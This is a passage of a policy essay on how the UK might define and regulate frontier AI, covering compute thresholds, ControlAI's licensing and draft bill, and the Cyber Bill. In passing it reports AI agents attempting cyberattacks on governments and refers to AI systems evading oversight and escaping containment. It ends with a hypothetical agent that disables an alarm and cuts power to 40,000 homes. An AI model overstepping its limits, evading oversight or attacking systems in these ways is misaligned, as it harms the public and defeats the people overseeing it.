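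The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) describe the bill quite differently, setting out two main changes. The bill would give regulators such as the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive a stronger duty to consider economic growth, and let ministers tell them what growth means in their field. It would also create "sandboxes", controlled trials in which the government temporarily relaxes rules so that businesses can test products in real conditions. The notes' examples include medical devices that use AI, self-navigating ships, and AI products that face rules in several sectors.

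The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), official guidance dated 8 July, describes powers to "temporarily modify or disapply legislation" for businesses the government has approved. This is close to the opposite of the binding rules Labour promised in 2024, because a business would join a sandbox voluntarily and gain relief from a rule. The briefing notes describe no duty on anyone who trains or releases a powerful model, so the bill does not need a compute threshold or any other definition of frontier AI.

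The notes do show that ministers had the possible loss of AI start-ups in mind that spring. According to the notes, nearly a third of the leaders of British AI start-ups were considering moving abroad because of complex regulation and a shortage of capital. A government worried about losing these companies had a political reason not to announce any new AI regulation, even rules for a handful of very large companies that need not affect start-ups.

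### A new prime minister and no technology department

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and soon decided to abolish DSIT. On 21 July, Koopman (2026) reported in *'Phenomenal waste of time'* that the decision had immediately raised questions. The next day, Saran (2026) described in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* how the Lords had used an urgent question to press the government on its strategy and funding for AI and science. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology policy across government. Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been assigned elsewhere.

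One of Kyle's aims had been to make AISI independent of DSIT, but DSIT no longer existed. Anyone who wanted to revive the bill would also have to settle which department was in charge of it. That was still unclear in October, when the Cabinet Office and the business and culture departments all put their names to AI announcements on the same day.

Burnham is free to introduce an AI bill even though the King's Speech in May left one out. He has already departed from the speech, which included a bill on digital identity, by scrapping that whole scheme in his first week as prime minister.

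On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that Starmer's ministers had explored compulsory testing of AI models before release, and that the work had lapsed. Kyle's bill had also centred on compulsory testing. Burnham's government therefore inherited the idea of compulsory testing, but nothing had been published on which developers it would apply to.

### Narayan's speech of October 2026

Pressure for a law grew that autumn, after reports that AI agents built by American companies had carried out or attempted cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. Kanishka Narayan, whom Burnham had given a seat in the cabinet as AI minister, initially resisted. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued at Labour's conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and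 data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

This was a bad argument. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, but no law forbids training a model. Even a ban on training in Britain would not affect models that American companies train elsewhere and sell to British customers. Narayan did treat a shortage of computing capacity as a kind of safeguard, which is unusual for a British minister. But he was talking about how many data centres the country has, which does not help in deciding how much training compute should bring a model within the law.

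Narayan sounded more open to legislation on 12 October, when he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College London. He immediately added that the government would not look to law alone, and he did not explain what would make a law necessary.

Narayan began with the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until the state appointed inspectors, initially four. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as new laws, and praised AISI and its more than one hundred technical experts. The comparison is awkward for a government without a frontier AI law, because the factory inspectors had a statute to enforce and a legal right to enter the mills, and AISI has neither.

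The measures that the government announced that day appear in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026):

- Government departments would use frontier AI more widely to find weaknesses in their own computer systems, after two pilots that had helped to identify and fix over a thousand.
- AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies that governments usually plan for.
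- Ministers would consider how organisations should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and would explore changes to the Cyber Bill to protect essential services, including from AI systems that evade human oversight.
- AISI was evaluating the newest models, following work with their developers and the US government.
- The government would support AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system, and would publish details in the coming months.

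Most of these measures are tasks for the government itself. The third was the most likely to create new legal duties, and a week later it led to the government's AI amendment to the Cyber Bill. None of the measures requires a developer to submit a model for testing or refers to training compute.

Narayan, Labour's AI minister, also advised "the companies developing the world's most powerful AI systems" to listen when their scientists warned of serious dangers, and not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. Labour's 2024 manifesto had used almost the same words to describe the companies for which it promised binding regulation.

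Burnham addressed the subject himself on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs question the prime minister. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) lists four principles that Burnham wants Britain to follow, including transparency and independent verification. Khan reported on 1 December that the government was still refusing to commit to new laws.

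## The case for using training compute

To turn Labour's promise into law, a minister would need a way to tell which companies it covered, ideally before they had built anything dangerous. Supporters of training compute think it is the best place to start. They treat it as a proxy for danger, arguing that a model's dangers are hard to observe, that compute is easy to count, and that the two are correlated closely enough for officials to use compute to decide which models to examine.

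Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler discuss compute as a filter of this kind in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos defend it in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. The UK government took a similar view in 2024, when it named compute as one of two proxies for capability.

Training compute can be a useful filter for choosing which models to test, even if it makes many mistakes. In an invented example, developers release 2,000 models in a year, 20 of them are dangerous, and AISI has enough staff to test 40. If AISI picks 40 at random, it will find no dangerous models about two-thirds of the time. If it tests the 40 trained with the most compute, and these include 12 of the dangerous models, it will miss only 8. The argument fails if models trained with more compute are no more likely to be dangerous than those trained with less.

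The case for compute thresholds depends heavily on the link between compute and capability. Average performance tends to rise with compute, although newer methods have complicated the relationship. Anyone who thinks compute no longer predicts capability will reject the thresholds, whatever their practical advantages.

### Advantages of a count over a test

The first advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. The developer has to reserve chips, electricity and engineers' time before it trains a large model, so it knows roughly how much compute the training will use. If it books 15,000 chips for 100 days and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, it will use about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if this estimate were wrong by a third in either direction, the model would still exceed the EU's threshold and fall below California's.

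A law based on planned training compute could impose duties from the first day of training, which a capability test cannot do. A company may extend a run that is going well, so the law could require it to report its planned compute at the start and its actual compute at the end.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. The table gives rough figures for a 100-day run, assuming the same chips, computing equipment that draws about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

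| Training compute | Chips | Electrical load | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 0.04 megawatts | $140,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 3.8 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 38 megawatts | $140 million |

A university department could do the smallest of these runs without anyone outside noticing. The largest needs nearly 40 megawatts, and the Cyber Bill, as introduced, covers data centres that serve only their owner from 10 megawatts. The people who sell the chips, connect the electricity and put up the building for a run that large all know that the site exists.

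Large numbers of chips are hard to hide, but it is easier to hide what they are being used for. The same building can train a model or answer customers' questions, and outsiders can't tell which from its electricity bill. A developer can also split a training run between several cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, so that none of them sees the total. Outsiders can often work out that a company had enough chips to cross a threshold, but they need its records to know whether it did.

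Training compute is also easier to agree on than test results. Two officials using the same logs and rules should get the same total, whereas two evaluators may disagree about which prompts to use, how many attempts to allow and what counts as success. An engineer who can read the logs can calculate the total, while some tests need specialists in weapons or hacking.

Training compute is also harder to manipulate than safety test results. A developer can deliberately run a weak safety test on its own model, but it can lower its compute total only by using less compute or falsifying the records. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own systems. A compute threshold still depends on the companies' figures, but a court can recognise a false figure much more easily than a deliberately weak test.

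Finally, a high threshold spares small firms. At the prices in the table, the chips for a training run at the EU's threshold cost about $14 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. A start-up that adapts someone else's model to draft contracts spends a tiny fraction of that.

A training-compute threshold would reliably exempt a start-up that fine-tunes an existing model only if the statute makes clear that the original developer's compute doesn't count towards the start-up's total. If it did count, a company of three people could become a frontier developer by spending $500 on fine-tuning a large open-weight model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines avoid this by treating a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that is about 1.3 × 10^25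 FLOP, which would cost roughly $18 million in chip rental.

This protection weakens as chips get cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a run that costs $14 million today will cost $3.5 million in four years. A fixed threshold would then cover companies that nobody had in mind when Parliament chose it.

### Well-resourced developers

Cost was central to the most detailed outside advice on Kyle's planned bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), by Jakob Mökander and five co-authors, recommended that the bill at first cover only "well-resourced developers of highly capable AI systems". The think tank, founded by the former Labour prime minister, had consulted people from companies including Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but stressed that contributors did not necessarily agree with every point.

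For the time being, Mökander and his co-authors would have exempted developers with few resources. They thought that large companies could best afford compliance, that the government could not police a technology so many people can use, and that rules for small developers would hold back innovation. They saw the bill mainly as a way for the government to learn about risks that were still limited in 2024 but might grow.

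The planned rules would apply only to developers that have money and a highly capable system. A large training run is good evidence of money and weaker evidence of capability, which helps explain why compute appealed to people writing rules for a handful of companies.

The paper nevertheless did not choose a figure. It called the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the US executive order's 10^26 imperfect proxies for risk, and considered a threshold of $100 million in training costs, taken from California's SB 1047. (The final bill in fact required both more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million, and the governor vetoed it later that month.) The paper pointed out that training may become cheaper and that a developer could build a small model for a harmful purpose.

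They concluded that the government would probably need "dynamic composite thresholds", which change over time and combine several imperfect measures, such as compute and training cost.

Combining compute and cost would help less than it seems to, because they are nearly the same measurement. The cost of a training run is mostly the number of chip-hours multiplied by their price. A small model built to find security flaws scores low on both. If the rental price in the table fell to $1 an hour, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million and would no longer meet SB 1047's definition, although it would be as capable as before. Pairing compute with tests of dangerous capabilities, as ministers had suggested that February, at least adds information that compute doesn't provide.

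The Tony Blair Institute also wanted AISI to remain a technical body, because companies might trust it less if it could punish them, but a Liberal Democrat peer proposed the opposite two years later.

### Lord Clement-Jones's amendment

By 26 August 2026, the UK Parliament's list of amendments to the Cyber Bill included a new clause from Lord Clement-Jones on the powers of the AI Security Institute. Unlike Baroness Kidron's red lines, which he had also signed, the clause mentions compute, in its definition of a frontier AI system.

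Subsection (1) would require the Secretary of State (a senior minister) to ensure that AISI or a successor body had three powers. The body could set safety standards for "certain frontier AI systems". It could inspect those systems, and the practices of the people developing or deploying them, to check whether they met the standards. If a system did not, the body could order its provider or operator to fix the problem, and could suspend or restrict the system.

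Under subsection (2), AISI could use these powers only if the system's capabilities posed a material risk to the security or resilience of the computer networks behind essential activities, such as supplying electricity. That includes a risk of catastrophic harm, or harm to national security, from the failure of those networks. A model that could help design a pathogen would not meet this condition unless it also posed such a risk to the networks.

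Under subsection (3), AISI must bear in mind that regulation should be proportionate, transparent and based on evidence, and must consider any relevant standards from the National Cyber Security Centre and the bill's other regulators. Subsection (4) requires the minister to make regulations on procedure, including how AISI gives notice and how a company can present its case and appeal.

Subsection (5) defines a frontier AI system as one that meets criteria the minister sets in regulations. The minister can base these criteria on "the computational resources used in training", on what the system can do, or on anything else the minister thinks relevant.

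Clement-Jones's amendment would have permitted a compute threshold without requiring one, because its criteria were joined by "or". A minister could have chosen a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a test of hacking ability, or annual revenue alone. Companies therefore could not have told from the Act whether it covered them.

The phrase about computational resources is also vague, and could mean total FLOP, chip-hours or even the money spent on them. It describes a property of a model, whereas the clause regulates systems. A chatbot, a programming tool and an agent that runs a company's computers can all use the same model, and so have the same training compute, but pose quite different risks. A minister who chose a compute threshold would have had to decide whether all three became frontier AI systems.

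Subsections (1) and (2) together create a more serious problem. AISI could inspect a system only if its capabilities posed a material risk, but it would need the inspection to find out what those capabilities were. If a developer refused to cooperate and its model had not yet caused any harm, AISI might have no evidence to justify an inspection.

Under the clause as Clement-Jones drafted it, a large training run might bring a system within the definition, but AISI would still have to show a material risk before it could inspect the system. Parliament could solve this by allowing AISI to inspect any system above a certain amount of training compute, while keeping the material-risk condition for orders to change or withdraw a system. Training compute would then be used to select systems for examination, as supporters of the measure intend.

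The clause was due for debate in the Lords' Grand Committee in September, after Clause 35. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) begins at Clause 37, so the committee had probably dealt with the clause before that list was published. The amendment papers do not show how ministers replied or whether Clement-Jones pressed the point or withdrew the clause. Like Kidron's, his clause had little chance of becoming law at that stage.

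On 4 September, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were already exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Three days later, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were also calling for emergency shutdown powers.

The government's own AI clause followed in October. On Smith's account, ministers could use it to inspect AI companies and to require developers to test their models, with sanctions for any that refused. Those powers are fairly close to the ones Clement-Jones had asked for. But the clause would cover developers as critical suppliers, so it would not need to define a frontier AI system. If that is right, ministers adopted something like his powers but did not need the part of his amendment that mentioned compute.

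### ControlAI's licences

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has proposed a much stricter use of compute. Its undated brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written after AISI took its present name in February 2025, would turn AISI into a regulator that issues three kinds of licence.

Under ControlAI's proposal, a developer would need a training licence before it trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. To get one, it would have to submit detailed plans for reducing risk that matched the commitments 16 companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Those companies promised to assess their models' risks, set limits beyond which the risks would be intolerable and explain how they would stay within them. The developer would also need procedures for shutting down a system that posed an unacceptable risk.

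ControlAI proposes the same threshold as the EU, 10^25 FLOP, but a company that crosses it in the EU takes on duties and can carry on training, whereas under ControlAI's proposal a developer could not start until the regulator agreed. A mistake in the threshold would therefore do more harm, because the developer of a harmless model above it would have to wait for permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a doubling time of six months for frontier training compute, so a developer that waited six months for a decision would fall behind by one doubling.

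The licence would also not be limited to a handful of companies. A training run at 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million (see the table above), which many start-ups with outside investors could afford. ControlAI might well accept this, since it is concerned with how dangerous the models are, not how many companies build them.

The compute licence would apply to cloud companies and data centres that run at more than 10^17 operations per second. This is a speed, so it can't be compared directly with the training threshold. They would have to track their hardware and carry out "know-your-customer" checks, which banks use to identify their clients. The aim is to stop people using large amounts of compute for unregulated AI development.

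That threshold is low enough that a university research centre could easily need a licence. Reaching it takes 250 chips at the sustained speed used above, or about 100 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips if the regulator counts their maximum speed. The brief does not specify which speed applies. Either way, the computing equipment would draw about a third of a megawatt or less, well under the 1 megawatt at which the Cyber Bill starts to cover data centres.

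At 10^17 operations per second, a data centre would take just over three years to perform 10^25 operations. ControlAI does not explain why it chose such a low limit, but it makes splitting a training run between suppliers harder. To finish in 100 days using only unlicensed data centres, a developer would need twelve of them, each running just below the limit. Coordinating a run across twelve sites is slow and awkward, but it might be possible for a company determined to avoid a licence.

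The regulator can also check information from the two licences against each other. If a developer reports a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP but its cloud supplier's records show that it rented enough chips for 3 × 10^25, the regulator has reason to ask questions. This partly answers the complaint that officials have to take companies' compute figures on trust.

An application licence would cover developers who build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless they made the model significantly more capable. Most small firms would get automatic approval, but they would still need a way to tell whether they had increased the model's capabilities, and ControlAI does not explain who would decide.

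ControlAI combined compute thresholds with prohibitions on certain capabilities, which its regulator could apply even to models below the thresholds. These capabilities include surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping from a designated environment and improving other AI systems. A dangerous model trained with little compute would therefore still be illegal, although the regulator would have to find it first. The last prohibition is so broad that, read literally, it might stop a programmer from using a chatbot to debug another model's training code.

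American companies train most of the leading models outside Britain. The biggest omission in ControlAI's brief is whether these companies would need a British training licence before selling access to British customers. If so, the regulator would be judging training runs that had already finished in another country. Otherwise, the licence would apply mainly to companies that chose to train in Britain, and they could avoid it by training elsewhere.

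### The draft superintelligence bill

In 2026 the same group, ControlAI, published a complete draft law with no training threshold, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The bill would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate an artificial superintelligence system, defined as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

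That definition is based on capability, and it is so extreme that nobody could safely wait for a test to show that a system had met it. The draft therefore also regulates what ControlAI calls precursors, which are things that bring superintelligence closer. It would ban automated AI research and require developers to take precautions against improving certain skills, including hacking and manipulating people. The government would have to monitor "precursor resources", and the Home Secretary would have to make compute the first of these.

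In ControlAI's draft, compute means the capacity to perform operations on chips designed mainly for AI. This measures a company's available hardware rather than the compute used to train a particular model, so a data centre used only to answer customers' questions still has compute.

The Home Secretary could designate companies that produce, supply or control compute in the United Kingdom, starting with those that have a significant share of the national total. Each designated company would have to keep a register of who it supplied, how much compute they received and what they wanted it for, as far as the company knew. The government could ask to see the register at any time.

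Companies would also regularly report to the government their total capacity and the proportion going to each customer above a share set by regulations. The government would then know about large users without anyone having to decide how many FLOP make a model dangerous.

A customer's share of one supplier's capacity is an odd thing to measure, however. Suppose ministers set the threshold at 5%. A customer using 5,000 of a supplier's 80,000 chips (just over 6%) would appear in the return. The same customer would not appear if its supplier had 200,000 chips, even though 5,000 chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A customer using 60 chips would appear if its supplier had only 1,000. The suppliers' own registers would list all of these customers, so officials could still find the large one by asking for the registers and adding up the entries.

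Another gap concerns developers that own their data centres. The government could designate such a company because it controls compute, but the register lists people to whom the company makes compute available, so a developer training its own model might have nobody to list. Its return would show the size of the data centre but not what the developer was using the chips for.

The draft deals with this partly by requiring any supplier, designated or not, to report a suspicion that somebody is using its compute to commit an offence under the Act. Relying on a company to report itself would be strange, although the draft does protect whistleblowers.

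Monitoring would also be limited by territory, because a company commits no offence under the draft if it carries out its activities wholly outside the United Kingdom, unless it directs or causes activities inside the country. ControlAI addresses this with a section that requires the government to seek an international agreement on banning superintelligence and monitoring its precursors. The territorial limit makes the British register more useful as a model for other countries than as a record of where the largest training runs take place.

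The draft has no bill number and names no MP or peer as its sponsor. A reader could still easily mistake it for a bill already before the Commons, because it is written like an Act of Parliament, down to the opening formula about the King's most excellent Majesty. Alex Sobel's call for a ban on superintelligence has the same general aim, but that doesn't show that he or anyone else has presented this text. The draft also has some drafting errors. For example, the section on penalties for failing to take precautions refers to subsection 13(7), which is about reviewing a government document, but the offence is in 13(9).

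### A figure in the Act or in regulations

Parliament could set a compute threshold in an Act, or a minister could set it in regulations, as Clement-Jones proposed. ControlAI proposes in its brief that a new AI Security Board define the thresholds for licences, with advice from scientists.

A figure in an Act offers more certainty than one in regulations. A company planning a training run two years ahead would know that only Parliament could change it. MPs and peers could propose a different figure and make ministers defend their choice. A court can quash regulations if the minister had no power to make them or chose irrationally, but it cannot strike down an Act.

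A threshold written into the bill provides certainty but can quickly become outdated. The Cyber Bill took about a year to reach the Commons debate on the Lords' amendments. If the largest training runs double in size every six months, they would have grown about fourfold in that time. A frontier AI bill that moved at the same speed would contain an outdated threshold when it became law, and changing it would take another bill.

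California's legislature put a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations in the statute and told a state department to recommend updates each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is also in the text of its AI Act, but the European Commission can amend it unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

Mökander and his co-authors preferred to leave thresholds out of the Act, at least at first. They thought it was too early for Parliament to define them and wanted the responsible departments, regulators and technical bodies to do so after consulting experts. They cited the law on self-driving vehicles as an example of a clear aim with flexible details. It requires vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and ministers work out the principles for judging this.

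Clement-Jones's amendment would have given ministers flexibility in defining frontier AI, but its subsection (5) does not say what a good definition should achieve, so Parliament would have had no standard for judging a minister's choice. This matters because a minister could reasonably move a compute threshold in either direction. Raising it as training runs grow would limit regulation to a handful of companies, while lowering it would help cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, since better algorithms achieve the same results with less compute.

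The usual safeguard is a parliamentary vote. Clement-Jones tabled a companion amendment that would have added regulations under his AISI clause to a list in Clause 42 of the Cyber Bill, apparently so that both Houses would have to approve them. ControlAI's draft bill generally uses a weaker procedure, under which regulations stand unless either House votes to annul them, as the Commons last did in 1979.

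The draft's exceptions are odd because both Houses would have to approve removing a single company from the government's register of compute suppliers, while ministers could set the share above which a customer appears in the returns without any vote. That share would determine how much the government learned about every large user in the country.

Ministers' own amendments to the Cyber Bill are more sensible. One set would let ministers order organisations not to use risky suppliers. Both Houses would have to approve regulations specifying which organisations could receive such orders, with a separate procedure for urgent cases, but regulations about how long ministers could take over a decision would not need a vote. A compute threshold determines whom a law covers, so by the same logic Parliament should vote on it too.

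Peers had already objected to smaller powers than this. Clement-Jones tabled amendments to stop ministers from altering parts of the Cyber Bill by regulation, including the list of matters that official reports on the law must cover, in response to the Lords committee that checks whether bills give ministers too much power. That committee seems unlikely to accept a minister being able to define frontier AI by reference to anything the minister thought appropriate, even though Clement-Jones himself had suggested it.

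A short, fixed timetable for reviews would also help. The Cyber Bill allows up to five years between the government's reports on how the legislation is working. Clement-Jones wanted to reduce this to three, and Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom to two. At the present pace, frontier training compute grows about a thousandfold in five years, 64-fold in three and 16-fold in two. Even two years is too long for a compute threshold, which would need a review every year.

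The best arrangement is probably for Parliament to put an initial compute threshold in the Act, state which dangers it is meant to identify, and let ministers change it by regulations that both Houses approve. MPs would debate the threshold, companies would have a definite figure to plan around, and ministers could revise it in weeks or months without another bill.

How much freedom ministers should have to set the compute threshold depends on what happens when a model exceeds it. If the company only has to fill in a form, a minister could reasonably choose the threshold and correct it later. If the company has to stop training until a regulator gives permission, or if its directors could go to prison, Parliament should set the threshold itself, even though that is slower.

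## The case for regulating by role and incident

Parliament would not need a compute threshold or a definition of frontier AI if the law depended on what an organisation does and what goes wrong there, rather than on which models it uses. Electricity companies and hospitals would have to protect their computer systems against every kind of failure, including failures caused by AI, and report serious incidents. The law would also cover any supplier they depended on heavily enough.

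The danger a model poses often depends on what people connect it to. A small model with permission to open circuit breakers can black out a town, which the largest model can't do if it only drafts letters. The electricity company decides which permissions to grant, so a duty on the company applies to the decision that creates the danger. That duty doesn't go out of date when developers change how they train models. Officials can also establish that a power cut happened, whereas to test capability they have to predict what a model might do when other people use it.

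Ministers took this view for most of 2026. In February Narayan told MPs that the government worked on AI risks "primarily at the point of use", according to the debate transcript in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). The Conservative white paper of 2023 made much the same argument, but it gave regulators only general principles to apply, whereas the Cyber Bill would give them duties to enforce.

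### How the Cyber Bill works

The bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, a committee transcript, calls the UK's only cross-sector cyber security regulations. A company comes within them because of its role:

- Operators of essential services supply things like electricity, drinking water and transport above a certain scale. The bill adds data centres and "large load controllers", companies that can remotely turn a lot of electrical demand up or down.
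- Relevant digital service providers run online marketplaces, search engines or cloud computing services.
- Managed service providers look after other organisations' IT systems. The bill brings them in for the first time.
- Critical suppliers are companies that a regulator designates one by one.

According to the law firm Travers Smith's guide *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the new categories include companies established abroad if they provide the relevant service in the UK.

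Small digital and managed service providers are mostly exempt. In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026), Narayan conceded that size was "not a complete or perfect proxy" for risk, and said the critical supplier provisions could bring in smaller companies that mattered. Supporters of compute thresholds similarly argue for using a number that is easy to check and giving somebody the power to correct the errors it produces.

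As introduced, the bill let a regulator designate a company as a critical supplier if it directly supplied an essential, digital or managed service. An incident in the company's own systems also had to be able to disrupt that service, with a significant effect on the economy or daily life. Lord Ravensdale's amendment, in UK Parliament's August list, proposed a stricter test. A regulator could not designate a supplier only because a single operator relied on it, and would have to consider how many services used the supplier, how easily they could replace it and whether a failure could spread between sectors.

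Ravensdale wanted to spare ordinary suppliers, but a leading AI developer would fit his test fairly well. If eight electricity companies all ran agents on the same model, one flaw could affect all eight. The regulator could identify this shared dependence by asking the companies which model they used.

Designating a supplier as critical achieves little by itself. A complaint in written evidence to the Commons committee was that the bill imposed no baseline duties on these suppliers. Ministers would have to add those duties through regulations.

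Under the reporting rules, a company must send its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre an initial notification within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a full one within 72 hours. An incident includes any event "capable of having" an adverse effect on a computer system, so it need not involve a hacker or do any damage. Baroness Neville-Jones wanted to change those words to "likely to have", which would have excluded some of the near misses that ministers later said they wanted to know about.

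Seventy-two hours is a short time to find out why an AI agent behaved strangely. Baroness Harding proposed a further report giving the likely root cause, due within a month, or within a month of the incident ending if it was still going on. Regulators would probably learn more about AI failures from this report than from the first two notifications.

The bill also lets ministers give directions to companies on national security grounds. In August 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the cyber minister, tabled amendments to add directions about particular vendors. *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that these directions could include a ban on buying from risky vendors, and *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) linked them to increasing attacks through suppliers. Ministers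 could use such a direction against a vendor of AI products without knowing how much compute went into training them.

### Megawatts and training compute

The Cyber Bill's numerical threshold for computing is based on a data centre's rated IT load, which is the power the site can supply, whether or not anyone is using it. The threshold is 1 megawatt for a data centre that rents space to customers and 10 megawatts for one that serves only its owner.

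The difference between the two figures makes sense if the aim is to protect services. Dozens of organisations may lose their systems at once when a shared data centre fails, whereas the failure of a company's private data centre mainly harms that company and its customers. A private site therefore has to be larger before its failure matters to the country.

Getting from megawatts to training compute takes several more facts:

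C = (P ÷ p) × r × t

Here P is the power available to AI chips, p the power each chip needs with its supporting equipment, r the operations per second that each chip sustains, and t the length of the training run in seconds. Suppose a developer fills its own 10-megawatt data centre with chips that need 1.3 kilowatts each and sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The data centre could power about 7,700 of them, which could perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days and twice as much in 200. Replacing them with chips that did twice as much work for the same electricity would double the total again, while the rated IT load would still be 10 megawatts.

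A private data centre rated at 9.9 megawatts could train a model well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and remain outside the Cyber Bill. A shared data centre rated at 1 megawatt would be covered even if it only stored hospital records. Both results are sensible for a cyber security law, because a week-long outage at the first site would set the developer's training back by a week, while one at the second might prevent doctors from seeing their patients' notes.

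Baroness Kidron's risk-based test would have let Ofcom, the communications regulator, override the megawatt thresholds for an important data centre. It would have had to pay particular attention to the site's customers and its connections to essential services. A half-megawatt data centre that handled calls for several ambulance services would be an obvious candidate for this.

Kidron's test would correct a flaw common to all size thresholds, but it would not cover data centres that only train models. Such a site has no outside customers and may have no connection to an essential service, so it would be a poor candidate under her test however dangerous its models were. The bill's data centre rules protect computers that other people rely on, so a law that used them to identify frontier developers would mostly cover the wrong companies.

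### From a technology-agnostic bill to an AI clause

In February 2026 the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed proposed requiring companies to report whether AI had played a part in an incident. His amendments referred to "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning", a definition with no compute threshold or capability test. Companies would have had to describe the systems involved and identify new kinds of failure, even if someone had prevented the damage. The national cyber incident team would then have had 72 hours to pass relevant technical information to AISI.

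Ben Spencer, the Conservative technology spokesman, introduced the amendments in committee without fully supporting them. He asked whether the government still planned an AI bill that might make them unnecessary, but the chair ruled that this was "not relevant now". Narayan asked MPs not to press the amendments. According to TheyWorkForYou's transcript, he argued that the bill was "technology-agnostic", that its reporting rules did not single out any risk factor, and that naming AI would give it undue priority.

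That was a reasonable argument against special safety duties for AI, but a weak one against asking companies to mention AI in their incident reports. Answering one more question on a form takes little effort. Without that question, regulators may receive fifty reports of "system failure" and never learn that the same model caused ten of them.

Peers returned to the subject at the bill's second reading in the Lords on 14 July. *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reported that they complained of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill. Several tried to address the gap without defining frontier AI. Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones would have added "an AI product or service" to the list of relevant digital services. Lord Tarassenko would have made digital service providers that rely on AI follow guidance from AISI as well as the Information Commission.

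Lord Birt and Lord Londesborough made perhaps the neatest proposal, although it was not aimed at AI. They wanted "relevant digital services" to include digital platforms and software, with the software category covering anyone who creates software for distribution. The bill would have stayed technology-agnostic and probably covered many AI developers, but its scope would have been far wider, also taking in companies that make payroll programs.

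In early September Baroness Lloyd refused to bring AI developers into the bill and, like Narayan, defended the bill as technology-agnostic. Her position lasted about six weeks. On 7 September Narayan told the Commons that frontier AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own. On 12 October he suggested changes to the bill, including near-miss reporting, which Mohamed had proposed eight months earlier.

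The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper describes its purpose as helping the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The powers to inspect and test that Smith describes go much further. The accounts are compatible, because an official who wants to know why an agent failed may need the developer's records and perhaps the model itself. But it matters a great deal whether ministers could use those powers only after an incident or at any time, and Smith's phrase "very broad discretion" suggests they could use them at any time.

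Neither account mentions training compute or a test of dangerous capabilities. By Smith's description, a company that had trained the largest model ever would not become a critical supplier if no essential service used that model.

The regulations due to follow could still introduce a narrower definition. Thousands of AI products might be used in essential services, and the government could not test them all. Ministers would have to set priorities, which they could base on the seriousness of the incident, the number of services that depend on a model, or the compute used to train it. Industry will presumably ask for a clear answer when the government consults on the regulations.

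### A power cut caused by an AI agent

Suppose a British electricity company uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance. A 30-person software firm in Leeds built the agent on a Chinese developer's open-weight model, and the agent runs on the electricity company's servers. Told to clear a backlog of faults, the agent switches off an alarm it classifies as broken, and 40,000 homes lose power for six hours.

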